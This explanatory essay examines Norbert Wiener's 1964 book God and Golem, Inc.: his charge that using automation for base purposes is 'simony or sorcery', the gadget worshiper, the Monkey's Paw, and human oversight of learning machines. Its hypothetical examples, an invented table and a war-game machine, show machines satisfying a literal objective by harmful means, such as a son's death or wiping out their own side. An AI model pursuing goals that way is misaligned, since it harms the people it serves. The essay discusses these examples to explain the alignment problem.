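# Norbert Wiener's comparison of automation with simony and sorcery

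## Who was Norbert Wiener, and what are simony and sorcery?

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener compared the misuse of automatic machines with two old religious offences, simony and sorcery. Simony is the buying or selling of church offices or spiritual powers. Sorcery, in the moral sense Wiener gave the word, is the use of great and seemingly magical powers for base purposes. On page 52 he applied both names to the use of automation for personal profit or nuclear war. A few pages later he retold the horror story "The Monkey's Paw" to show how a machine can do what a person asks and still ruin that person. Later writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, have drawn on the same part of the book.

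Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who spent most of his working life at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He first became famous as a child. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* (2005), describes how Wiener's father, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, drilled him at home and sent him to Tufts University at eleven. He had a degree in mathematics at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. His reputation as a pure mathematician rested partly on a rigorous way of handling families of random, wiggly curves, which proved useful in the Second World War. A gunner firing at an aeroplane has to aim where it will be when the shell arrives, but he knows only its past track, and the pilot is swerving. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed a control system that treated the possible paths statistically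 and calculated the best prediction. The army wanted something it could mass-produce sooner, and chose a simpler design from Bell Laboratories.

This line of work became cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. The name comes from the Greek word for steersman. A steersman works by feedback, comparing results with aims along the way and correcting course. Wiener thought the same mathematics could describe a gun's control system, a nervous system and an automatic factory. He set this out in *Cybernetics* (1948) and, for a more general audience, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

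By then he had fallen out with the people most likely to pay for such machines. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki outraged him, and by Dyson's account he resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers for a controlled missile project, Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He conceded that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, but argued that giving out scientific information was no longer a "necessarily innocent act" and said he would publish nothing more that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do harm.

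Two years later he turned down a manufacturer. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, told the head of the American car workers' union that a leading corporation had asked him whether to go into automatic control. He knew it could be done with a cheap, fast computing machine that would take readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, move the shafts of the plant's machinery, and receive reports of the shafts' final positions. This would lead to "the factory without employees", and he guessed that a crisis of unemployment would follow in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war sped up the change. He offered his ideas to the union free of charge and said he would back it whether it went into the business itself and kept the profits for labour or tried to suppress the ideas.

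By 1950 Wiener had refused a weapons project and a profit-making one, and the sin he named in 1964 has the same two branches, probably not by accident. He did not oppose automation itself. Dyson stresses how warmly he wrote about what automatic machinery could do for poor countries, and Wiener advised the Indian government on industrial policy. He worried about who would control the machines and for what purpose, a subject he also discussed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*.

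### The book

*God and Golem, Inc.* is 95 pages long. It grew out of lectures that Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, though he rewrote and rearranged all of the material (pp. viii–ix). The preface is dated 30 August 1963, and Wiener died in Stockholm the following March. Soon afterwards, Crichton reviewed the book for *The Harvard Crimson* in *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, calling it Wiener's first posthumous publication. He found it fascinating but hard to follow, compared Wiener to a mountain goat bounding from peak to peak, and complained that Wiener left out the connections between his points. The connection between the remarks on sin and the remarks on machines is hard to work out for the same reason.

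Wiener lists three subjects (p. 11): machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machines and people.

Wiener uses "learning machine" to mean one that adjusts its own method to score better on a fixed test of success, the "criterion of merit" (p. 14). His example is a checkers (draughts) program by A. L. Samuel of IBM. The sort of machine Wiener describes scores each legal move using a weighted combination of factors such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, then plays the move with the highest score. After a run of games, it reviews the results and changes the weights, perhaps from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, to favour whatever appeared mostly in games it won (pp. 19–21). The procedure does not change what counts as winning. Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, lost to his own program rather consistently until he had more instruction and practice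 (p. 22).

The pages on reproduction are the most technical in the book, and Wiener advises readers who dislike rough going to skip them. He wants a copy that does what the original does, even if it looks different. His method feeds the same random electrical noise into a machine whose insides are unknown and into each of a set of standard circuits. It then multiplies the unknown machine's output by that of each circuit and averages each product over time. The averages give the proportions in which to combine the circuits to behave like the unknown machine. If the averages directly set the dials that control those proportions, no person needs to step in (pp. 42–44). Wiener offers this only as proof that a machine can copy a machine, and he says that living things do it differently (p. 30).

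Wiener's third heading covers artificial hands that respond to electrical signals from the forearm muscles, and translating machines with a human expert as their critic (pp. 74–80). It also covers ethics and includes his comparison of automation with simony and sorcery. He writes that this part of the subject concerns some of the worst moral traps awaiting his generation and has close ties to old legends about magic (pp. 13–14).

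### Why religion comes into it

Wiener, who was not religious, discusses religion because it shares some topics with cybernetics, not to defend or attack any creed. Knowledge is tied to communication and power to control, and judging human purposes belongs to ethics and a good part of religion (p. 3). He therefore takes situations from religious books that resemble situations in cybernetics and draws what he calls "limited analogies" between them (p. 8).

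For his comparison to work, Wiener has to avoid absolutes such as omnipotence. He gives the example of a heckler at a religious meeting who asks whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener sees the same kind of trouble in dividing infinity by infinity, which has no single answer (pp. 6–7). He proposes to read "omnipotent" as a reverent way of asserting very great power. Religious stories then resemble problems an engineer might recognise. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, who is one of God's own creatures. The Devil would be a fool to play against an all-powerful God, but if God is only very powerful, the contest is real and God may well lose it (pp. 15–17). Wiener puts the inventor of a game-playing machine in the same position as God in these stories.

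The book won the 1965 National Book Award for Science, Philosophy and Religion. Wiener had died, so Jerome Wiesner, later president of MIT, spoke in his place and described the book's conclusion as nearly the reverse of what Wiener wrote. According to WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017), Wiesner presented the comforting conclusion that man cannot threaten God, who made him, and so the machine cannot threaten man.

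Wiener admits that he is forcing the religious material into his own frame, and compares himself to an anatomist, who can explore only by cutting (p. 9). It is therefore fair to judge his comparison with simony by whether it holds where his argument depends on it, even if it doesn't fit everywhere. A reader need not believe in God to accept the comparison.

The golem of the title is an artificial man from Jewish legend, whom a learned rabbi makes out of earth and brings to life with words. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* traces the idea to a few lines of the Talmud, in which a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira finds that the creature cannot speak and orders it back to dust. Medieval mystics added the method of reciting permutations of Hebrew letters over the earth. In the version most people know, Rabbi Loew of Prague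 shapes a man from river mud to protect the Jewish quarter from pogroms. That version comes most directly from a 1909 literary forgery by another rabbi, Yudl Rosenberg.

Wiener makes little use of any of this. He mentions that the Rabbi of Prague persuaded the Emperor Rudolf of his powers (pp. 49–50), and on the last page he calls the machine the golem's modern counterpart. He says he chose the title because he had discussed creation by God, man and machines under one heading (p. 95). He never explains the "Inc." The most likely clue is his remark, after mentioning the rabbi, that an inventor who could show a computing-machine company that his magic was useful to it could cast black spells until doomsday at no personal risk (p. 50).

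### Simony, sorcery and the Host

The word "simony" comes from Simon, known in Christian tradition as Simon Magus (Simon the magician), whose story is in the New Testament at *Acts 8:9–24*. Simon has long amazed the people of Samaria with his sorceries, and they take him for "the great power of God". Then a Christian preacher, Philip, arrives, and the people accept baptism into the new faith, as does Simon. Peter and John, two of the apostles who lead the early church, come from Jerusalem and lay their hands on the converts, who receive the Holy Ghost, the spirit of God. Simon sees this and offers the apostles money for the power to do the same. Peter tells him that his money can perish with him, since he thought he could buy a gift of God, and urges him to repent. Simon asks the apostles to pray for him.

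Simon is thus a sorcerer before he becomes the first simoniac, so the two terms Wiener joins already applied to one man. Peter, however, rebukes him only over the money and does not mention the sorcery.

In *Whether simony is an intentional will to buy or sell something spiritual*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 100), the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas gives three reasons why selling spiritual things is wrong. First, no earthly price can match their worth. Second, the seller does not own them, because church officials only hand out what belongs to God. This is true even of the Pope, so he too can commit simony. Third, spiritual things begin as a free gift, so selling them goes against their origin. Simon only tried to buy, but Aquinas says he wanted the power so that he could make money from it. People who sell spiritual things therefore share his intention, and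 people who buy them copy his act.

On this account, the trade itself is wrong, so someone who bought a bishopric and then ran it kindly and well would still be guilty. The trade doesn't have to involve money. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Simony* counts any exchange of spiritual for worldly things, and Infoplease's *simony* includes high office among the things that might be given in exchange. Clergy who commit simony risk excommunication, and under a 1503 law of Pope Julius II it invalidates even the election of a pope.

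In Catholic teaching, according to the National Catholic Register's *What Catholics Need to Know About Magic, Divination and the Occult*, a sorcerer calls on evil spirits to tame hidden forces and gain supernatural power over other people. Unlike Simon, who wanted to buy God's power, the sorcerer looks for power outside God. Wiener uses "sorcery" in a moral sense that doesn't involve spirits, to mean the use of great power for a bad purpose.

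Wiener's main illustration of sorcery is a person who takes the Host, whose power is good and comes from God, and turns it to his own advantage (pp. 50–51). The Host is the bread that a priest consecrates at Mass, the central act of Catholic worship. According to the USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, this sacrament makes the true body of Christ "substantially present". To a believer the Host is therefore holy in itself. The Catechism has a separate word for treating it unworthily, sacrilege, which Wiener does not use.

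## What exactly does Wiener call a sin?

Wiener begins his discussion of sorcery with an accusation against his own subject, cybernetics. He has just argued that God's creation of man, the breeding of animals and the copying of machines may all be the same kind of event, and he expects readers to dislike the idea. He writes that people took offence when Darwin compared them to apes, and that they take more offence at being compared to a machine. He says each such idea attracts some of the blame that earlier ages attached to sorcery (p. 47), and that "in many minds" cybernetics now attracts it (p. 49).

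Wiener doesn't accept the charge. He argues that refusing even to consider something new and disturbing has "no particular ethical merit" (p. 47), and that as long as people can make automata, studying how to make them is a legitimate form of curiosity (pp. 52–53). He later takes the word "sorcery" from his critics and applies it to different people, who use the machines in a certain way.

Two commentaries misread Wiener's sentence about blame. *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (Ambrus, 2020) quotes it as if it were Wiener's own view, to support the idea that cybernetics gathers a power like black magic by ignoring the boundaries between machines, living things and society. *Cultivating Intelligence*, an Urbanomic excerpt on AI ethics and the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, presents the blame as a consequence of the machines' literal-mindedness, but Wiener gives hurt pride as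 the reason on p. 47 and does not bring up literal-mindedness until p. 59.

Wiener's history is loose here. He says that two hundred years before he wrote, the Inquisition would have dealt with any scholar who claimed to make machines that learned games or copied themselves, unless he could persuade a great patron that he could make gold (p. 49). But in 1770, close to Wiener's date, Wolfgang von Kempelen showed a supposed chess-playing automaton to the Empress Maria Theresa in Catholic Vienna. It was a fraud with a man hidden inside, and it later toured Europe to great applause. Wiener's example of a magician with a patron is Rabbi Loew, but Ambrus dates the earliest text that places the golem legend in Prague to 1834, more than two centuries after the rabbi died. These problems don't undermine Wiener's argument, which depends only on people having once feared such work.

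### The misuse of a good power

To explain why sorcery counts as a sin, Wiener takes the case of the Black Mass, a perverted form of the Catholic Mass. An outsider finds it meaningless and obscene. The believer and the sorcerer take it seriously because both hold that the priest works a real miracle when he consecrates the Host, and that the consecrated Host can work further miracles. They also agree that only an ordained priest can consecrate it, and that he never loses this power, though an unfrocked priest uses it at the peril of damnation (p. 50). Given these beliefs, Wiener thinks it natural that some soul, "damned but ingenious", should try to get hold of the Host and use it for himself. He considers the Host's magic "intrinsically good" and says the central sin of the Black Mass is turning that magic to ends other than the glory of God, rather than any orgies (p. 51).

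By the standards of his Church, the sorcerer in this account knows what the Host is and what it can do. His only fault is what he wants to use it for.

Wiener's term "Black Mass" covers at least two things that historians keep apart. The older is private misuse of the Mass. A church council at Toledo in 694 condemned priests who said Masses for the dead on behalf of living people, hoping to kill them, and in 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council told churches to lock up the Host to prevent abuse. The other is the Black Mass as a staged ceremony, which came much later. Historians usually start with Paris around 1680, when police investigating a ring of poisoners heard that a priest named Guibourg had said Masses over a naked woman's body to secure the love of Louis XIV for a client. The evidence came from frightened prisoners, so nobody can be sure how much of it happened. The version in which people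 gather mainly to mock God owes a lot to French fiction, especially Huysmans's novel *Là-bas* (1891). Wiener's explanation fits the early abuses and the Paris case, in which people used the Mass to get something they wanted. It doesn't fit the novelists' version, but his argument doesn't depend on that version.

Wiener then says that this was also the sin of Simon Magus (p. 51), which isn't quite right. Simon offered money for a power he did not have, while the priest at a Black Mass misuses a power he has. Wiener is more interested in how Simon saw the offer. He imagines Simon's "puzzled aggrievement" when Peter refused to sell, since the bargain had seemed honourable and natural to Simon. Wiener adds that most of his colleagues have met the same attitude after declining to sell an invention to a "modern captain of industry". He had himself turned down a manufacturer in 1949. The comparison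 puts the industrialist in Simon's position and the inventor in Peter's, which is rather flattering to the inventor.

Wiener also cites Dante, who he says sent notorious simoniacs of his own time to the bottom of Hell (p. 51). Canto 19 of the *Inferno* places them in the eighth of the nine circles, above the traitors, who are held in ice in the ninth. The simoniacs are upside down in holes in the rock, with flames on the soles of their feet. One of them, Pope Nicholas III, expects two later popes to join him. Diviners and sorcerers are in the next ditch, with their heads twisted back to front. Dante gives the two groups separate sins and separate punishments, but Wiener goes on to combine the sins into one.

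Wiener writes that simony was a common vice in Dante's churchly world and is of course extinct in the rational present. He then writes "It is extinct" three times, first with an exclamation mark, then a full stop, then a question mark (p. 52). He says the powers of the machine age may not be supernatural, but they seem so to ordinary people. He adds that people may no longer feel bound to use great powers for the glory of God, but they still think it improper to use them for "vain or selfish purposes".

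Wiener defines the sin as using "the magic of modern automatization to further personal profit" or to let loose nuclear war, and he proposes to call it "Simony or Sorcery" (p. 52). A few lines later he describes it more generally as the use of great powers for base purposes. MIT Technology Review quotes the general version in connection with his opposition to the military-industrial complex, and so keeps the emphasis on what the powers are used for.

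Wiener's definition of the sin doesn't mention ignorance. The only person in the paragraph who fails to understand the machines is the man in the street, an onlooker. A factory owner can be guilty of this sin even when his machines do exactly what he intended. An engineer with decent aims who loses control of his machine does not commit it, though he may be guilty of something else.

Nuclear war is the harder of the two cases to fit to Wiener's definition, because hardly anybody aims to end the world. Wiener describes some smaller purposes on pp. 61–62. If nuclear war makes no military sense, the Army and Navy lose much of their reason to exist, and "the poor loyal generals and admirals" lose their jobs. The missile companies lose an ideal market, in which the customer can use each product only once. People with a career or a sale at stake therefore have a motive to believe that a country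 could survive such a war, and to plan accordingly. Their purposes are base enough to meet the definition, although they don't want the catastrophe itself.

### The gadget worshiper

After defending curiosity, Wiener turns to motives for automatization that he considers "sinful in themselves" (p. 53). He attributes them to the gadget worshiper, who is an engineer or an organizer of engineers. Wiener knows the type best from free enterprise but says that it exists under communism too, so the desire for profit can't define it.

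Wiener's gadget worshiper wants power and is impatient with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable. You can recognise him by his choice of meek, hard-working subordinates, who are mostly useless once they stop being "limbs at the disposal of his brain" (pp. 53–54). He is delighted to learn that a machine can take over some of their functions. Wiener compares the machine to the slave of Aladdin's lamp, who never asks for a day off or a television set. The master also escapes moral reproach, since this servant will not give him so much as a questioning glance if his plans are a little shady (p. 55).

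The gadget worshiper comes closest to the sin on p. 52 when he replaces human employees with machines. Employees can refuse a base order, tell a newspaper about it, or at least show their unhappiness, so replacing them removes an obstacle to whatever he has in mind. Wiener calls this kind of mastermind a sorcerer "in the full sense of the word" (p. 55).

Wiener thinks a second motive must matter a good deal, though he admits it is hard to establish in any particular case. It is the wish to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing the responsibility elsewhere. A person can leave the decision to chance, to superiors whose policies he cannot challenge, or to a machine that he "cannot fully understand" but takes to be objective (p. 54). Lack of understanding serves here as an excuse, because it is hard to blame a man for obeying a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow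 and everybody assumes is impartial.

Not all of Wiener's examples are clearly evasions of responsibility. In one, shipwrecked castaways draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Everyone in the boat understands how lots work, and people who agree to share a risk equally have arguably accepted responsibility for the result. In 1842 an American judge, trying a sailor who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, told the jury that drawing lots would have been the fair way to choose.

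Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, told a court in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had only obeyed orders. The court sentenced him to death in December, the month before Wiener's lectures at Yale. Eichmann knew where the trains were going. He blamed his superiors, and his defence didn't depend on any process that he couldn't understand.

With the firing squad, the officer in charge creates the ignorance on purpose, by loading some of the rifles with blanks so that each man can hope he did not kill the prisoner. This example is the closest to Wiener's mechanical device, because not knowing eases the conscience. Wiener is certain that the official who pushes the button in "the next (and last) atomic war" will comfort himself in the same way, whichever side he is on (p. 54).

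Wiener's last example is the vow to sacrifice the first living creature one meets after returning home safely, which he calls an old trick in magic (pp. 54–55). Jephthah makes a vow much like this in the Book of Judges, and his daughter comes out of the house to greet him. Jephthah then acts as if he had no choice, although he chose to make the vow.

Nemenyi (2023), in *Robot Makes Free*, an essay on Wiener and the idea of the robot, says that the gadget worshiper creates obedient workers who shirk all responsibility. He then identifies the worshiper with the human "cogs and levers and rods" of Wiener's earlier books, and gives Eichmann as an example. In Wiener's text, the worshiper is the master and the cogs are his staff. Nemenyi's reading has some merit, since a man in the middle of an organisation can be both, as Eichmann was. But the two roles involve different motives even when they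 lead to buying the same machine, because the master wants obedience and the functionary wants protection from blame.

### Three faults

In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview he gave U.S. News & World Report three weeks before he died, Wiener said that the danger from computers was essentially "intellectual laziness". He said some people were so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they no longer worked out what they could and couldn't leave to machines. If they let the machine decide even how it should be used, because they worshipped it or were unwilling to make decisions, they were in for trouble, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". He estimated that people were using computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said that in many of the others they were using the machine to buy intelligence that wasn't there.

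Laziness and cowardice are different faults, however, and Wiener mentions neither in his definition of the sin. Between them, the book and the interview describe three ways the person in charge of a machine can go wrong: he may have a base purpose, disown a decision that is really his, or rely on a process he does not understand.

Each of these faults can occur without the others. The factory owner who knows his machines thoroughly and signs every order himself has only the first. The men in the firing squad may have only the second, if the sentence was just. A good example of the third is Wiener's medical machine that completes a diagnosis without a doctor, which he expects to produce "much ill health and many deaths" sooner or later (p. 81). A hospital that installs one may want only to cure people and may be ready to take the blame.

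The hospital needn't be lazy either. In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener wrote that a machine can outperform people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, and that they may work out how it did the task only long after it has finished, when their criticism is no use. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) quotes another passage from the article, where Wiener says that programming of this kind removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Even a careful and honest designer can lose that understanding just by using the technique.

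The two problems also need different remedies. Making a machine transparent will not stop its owner from using it to pursue a bad aim more efficiently, and a hospital with good intentions still needs a way to find out why its machine gave the wrong diagnosis.

The first and third faults are the easiest to confuse in a summary. Urbanomic confuses them by giving literal-mindedness as the reason for the charge of sorcery and leaving out the base purpose. Nemenyi's summary doesn't clearly separate the second fault from mere obedience. Wiener is partly to blame, because he calls the gadget worshiper a sorcerer without saying which of the man's motives makes him one, and in the interview he treats laziness and cowardice as the same thing.

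Wiener's remark in U.S. News & World Report that a prospect should frighten people if they apply it "without understanding" could easily add to the confusion, because he is talking about computer memories made from substances like genes. He was more specific about nuclear weapons. He wanted systems that would show people what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and especially when not to push it, rather than systems that would tell them when to push it. Such a machine would leave the decision with a person and give him some understanding on which to base it.

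### How well the comparison holds

Wiener's comparison with simony fits the purposes for which a power is used, but not the buying and selling of it. For Aquinas, the trade itself was the offence, whatever the buyer did afterwards. Wiener does not object to the sale of computers, which companies had been selling for more than a decade by 1964. His definition covers only the misuse of a power, which is the sorcery half of the comparison. Simony in the strict sense appears only in the short scene with the captain of industry, where the inventor refuses to sell.

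Wiener says his argument about sin does not depend on belief in God. With or without that belief, "not all things are equally permitted to us", and as long as people keep any trace of ethical judgment, using great powers for base purposes will be the full moral equivalent of sorcery and simony (p. 52). He names Hitler as the person who thought otherwise.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had published the best argument against this six years earlier, in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958). She held that the special moral sense of words such as "ought" came from a belief in divine law. Keeping that sense without the belief, she argued, is like calling people criminals after criminal courts have been abolished and forgotten. On this view, Wiener's use of "sin" gets its force from a religion he does not hold. His use of "simony" depends on religion even more, since the offence consists of trading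 in what belongs to God.

In Wiener's defence, he claims only an equivalence, and his general definition works without the religious word. Anscombe herself recommended replacing "morally wrong" with more specific terms such as "unjust", and "base" is such a term. An atheist can recognise a base purpose and see that it matters more when the person who has it controls an automatic factory or a missile. The accusation therefore keeps most of its force, but it loses the idea that some powers are not for sale at any price or for any purpose. A secular reader would need a separate argument for that.

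The weakest part of Wiener's account is its treatment of profit. Taken literally, it puts the owner of an automated bakery in the same category as someone who starts a nuclear war, and Wiener offers no argument for this. The usual defence of profit is Adam Smith's, that the baker feeds the town by looking after his own interest. Similarly, a company that makes artificial limbs for money still helps the people who need them. Even Aquinas is milder than Wiener. He thought there was something base about trade for gain alone, but he allowed a trader to seek a moderate profit to support his household or help the poor.

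The case for Wiener depends on what he expected automatization to do. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he argued that any labour that competes with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slave labour, and he regarded the automatic machine as such a competitor. He also complained that industrialists wanted any new industrial power left to whichever entrepreneurs cared to invest in it. In 1964 he told U.S. News & World Report that a factory could now easily produce more than its whole market could consume, and that automatization "no longer fits in with laissez faire". If he was right, Smith's defence fails for automatization, because the owner's gain no longer benefits the town.

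That supports a charge only against people who use automatization for their own profit and don't care what it does to everybody else, which is narrower than the charge Wiener wrote down but probably what he meant. He had been happy for the car workers' union to go into automatic control and keep the profits for labour, and on p. 83 of the book he objects to treating either Marxism or free enterprise and the profit motive as permanent.

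## Why does Wiener turn from sin to "The Monkey's Paw"?

After describing the gadget worshiper, Wiener warns him that sorcery is a sin leading to Hell and also "a personal peril in this life" (p. 56). He says that the Church's warning also appears in legends, myths and literature, and he retells three stories as evidence. With these stories, he turns from the sorcerer's motives to what the sorcerer gets.

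### The three stories

The first story is from the *Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman pulls up a sealed jar and lets out a jinni, a spirit that King Solomon had shut inside it. The jinni once meant to reward whoever freed it, but it has waited so long that it now intends to kill its rescuer. The fisherman plays on its vanity until it climbs back into the jar to show that it can fit, then seals the jar and throws it into the sea (p. 56).

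In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy has to fill a water barrel while his master is out. He uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch the water, which it does quickly and well. When the barrel overflows, he doesn't know the words to stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home (p. 57).

Nobody rescues the English family in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902). A sergeant-major back from India shows them a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the son's factory tells the parents that their son has died in an accident and that the company, without accepting responsibility, is offering them £200. They use the second wish to ask for him back. When something knocks at the door that night, they use the third to send it away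 (pp. 58–59).

Wiener concludes that magic is dangerous because it is "singularly literal-minded". It "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for" (p. 59). He expects the same of automation, particularly when the machines learn. This explanation fits Jacobs's story exactly and Goethe's fairly well, since the apprentice never told the broom when to stop. It doesn't fit the story of the fisherman and the jinni, because the fisherman asks for nothing and the jinni wants to kill him anyway.

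In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener treated literal-mindedness and independence as separate dangers. He compared the paw to a decision-making machine that cannot learn and is therefore completely literal-minded. He compared the jinni to a machine that learns, because nothing obliges such a machine to make the decisions its owner would have made. In a 1949 draft, which Vice quotes, he had likewise written that any independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". By 1964 he was comparing learning machines to the paw instead. Both comparisons can be right, because a learning machine may use methods nobody expected and still follow the test that scores it entirely literally.

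The 1960 article in *Science* includes all three stories and adds a more ordinary example. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener attributes such failures to incomplete communication between two very different agents about the purpose they are supposed to share. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he writes, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be what they truly want and not just a "colorful imitation of it". The condition matters because a badly chosen purpose does less harm if somebody can stop the machine.

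Wiener's most serious case is the war game. Unless the definition of victory includes survival, a machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side (p. 60). Wiener knew of no evidence against the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. He thought nobody could write the rules properly, because war games always lag behind real war and no one alive had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons (pp. 60–61).

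### Why learning doesn't correct the wish

Learning does not lead a machine to discover that its owner would like to survive, and Wiener's game-player shows why. Suppose it weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces at 9:4:4, and has to choose between two moves. (The moves are invented, but the weights are Wiener's.) The first move earns 2 for command, 0 for mobility and 1 for pieces, so it scores 18 + 0 + 4 = 22. The second earns 1, 2 and 2, so it scores 9 + 8 + 8 = 25, and the machine plays it. After a run of games, the machine changes the weights to 10:3:2. The first move still scores 22, but the second now scores only 20, so the machine plays the first.

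The machine has revised its criteria for a good move, using games won as the test. No part of the program checks whether winning was a good idea, so more experience will only make it better at winning.

In checkers this is harmless, since winning is all anyone wants from the program. Wiener says that even an intelligent child can tell who has won a board game. His opposite extreme is the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and no player could learn a successful policy (pp. 25–26). Most human aims fall in between, because people can write a definite test for them, but the test will leave out things they care about.

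Suppose a machine looks for ways to get £200 for the family in Jacobs's story, and scores each one as the number of pounds minus the number of days it takes. The figures are again invented.

| Way of getting £200 | Days | Score | Score once the son must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The son dies at work and the company pays | 1 | 199 | Not allowed |
| The son loses a hand at work and the company pays | 2 | 198 | 198 |
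| Somebody robs a neighbour | 5 | 195 | 195 |
| A relative lends the money | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| The family saves it out of wages | 1,000 | −800 | −800 |

On the first scoring, the machine picks the son's death. When the parents add that he must survive, it picks the loss of his hand. When they add that he must not be hurt, it picks robbing the neighbour. The loan ranks first only after the parents have thought of and forbidden every faster, worse method. The score neither rewards nor penalizes harm, and decent methods tend to be slow, so the machine will sacrifice anything the score leaves out to save a single day.

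A broader rule such as "nobody may come to harm" would shorten the list, but then somebody has to define harm and decide whether it includes, for example, a debt the family can barely repay. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) make the same point about ordinary speech in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, using an exchange from a book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other person answers that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. No request can list every such reading in advance, but people can still understand each other because the listener usually knows what the speaker wants.

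### Catching the mistake in time

Wiener's main remedy is feedback in which a person does the checking. The danger is much greater when the checking happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car controlled by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take control when he saw a tree coming (p. 62). The parents in Jacobs's story had no way to take control, and they learned how the paw would raise the money only when the man from the factory told them.

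Even a working off switch is useful only if the operator knows in time when to use it. In 1960 Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position. Goethe's apprentice has the opposite problem. He knows the broom must stop, but he might drown if he had to look up the spell in his master's library.

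Wiener has less faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He accepts them for dangers that people already understand but thinks they have very little value against dangers that nobody has recognised (pp. 63–64). He doesn't mention the further difficulty that neither the paw nor the machine that wins the war game ever breaks down, so a device that waits for a breakdown would never come into action.

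Wiener also rejects the idea that automation will spare people hard thinking. Someone doing a job himself can look a little way ahead and adjust as problems come up, but the designer of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step (p. 63). In the past, people could be vague about what they wanted without doing much damage because they lacked the power to do more (p. 64). In the 1954 book, Wiener had called the ability to decide what one wants "know-what", as opposed to know-how. His example of someone who lacked it was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared only about the mechanism, not the music.

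Wiener's most practical proposal is to put a human critic inside the system, and he works it out for machine translation (pp. 76–81). He first considers a mechanical test in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, a second translates it back, and an English reader checks that the result matches the original. Wiener says this test may be necessary but not sufficient. For example, two machines that left the English unchanged would pass it.

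Wiener therefore prefers an expert translator who trains the machine as a teacher trains pupils. The machine can offer several versions of each sentence, so the expert can choose among them early instead of correcting a finished text. He wants the same arrangement for medical diagnosis, and he thinks learning machines with a human arbiter will have far more uses than those without one (p. 85).

The critic supplies judgment that nobody has managed to write down as rules. The critic must therefore know the subject, but Wiener repeats on the same page that atomic war has no experts.

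### Base purposes and badly stated wishes

Wiener writes as if the sin and the accident belonged together. He calls sorcery a two-edged sword and says that "sooner or later it will cut you deep" (p. 56). But he gives no reason why wicked people should word their wishes worse than good people do, and either can word a wish well or badly.

| | Well-stated wish | Badly stated wish |
|---|---|---|
| **Good purpose** | A hospital gets the diagnoses its patients need | Jacobs's couple get £200 and lose their son |
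| **Base purpose** | An owner gets exactly the profit he wanted and ruins his town | A general who wants to keep his job gets a victory that wipes out his own side |

The couple in Jacobs's story are not wicked. They want the money to pay off their house, and their son suggests the sum. The factory owner, by contrast, commits Wiener's sin, gets exactly what he wished for, and may die rich. The moral charge depends on the purpose of the wish, while the practical warning depends on its wording, so neither is evidence for the other.

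The two subjects have a looser connection, which probably explains why one led Wiener to the other. The gadget worshiper wants a servant that never questions him, but an employee who might object to a shady order might also object to a stupid one. A master who replaces him with a machine loses the employee's common sense as well as his conscience. For example, a clerk told to raise £200 by tomorrow would ask what it was for, or say that there was no decent way to do it.

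Obedient human staff can be as bad as machines, and in 1954 Wiener extended his warning to armies and corporations that use people as cogs. He thought such organizations would never give the right answers to the wrong questions. A kind employer who automates to save money takes the same risk as an unscrupulous one.

### Samuel's objection

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* four months after it appeared. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what somebody has put into a machine comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

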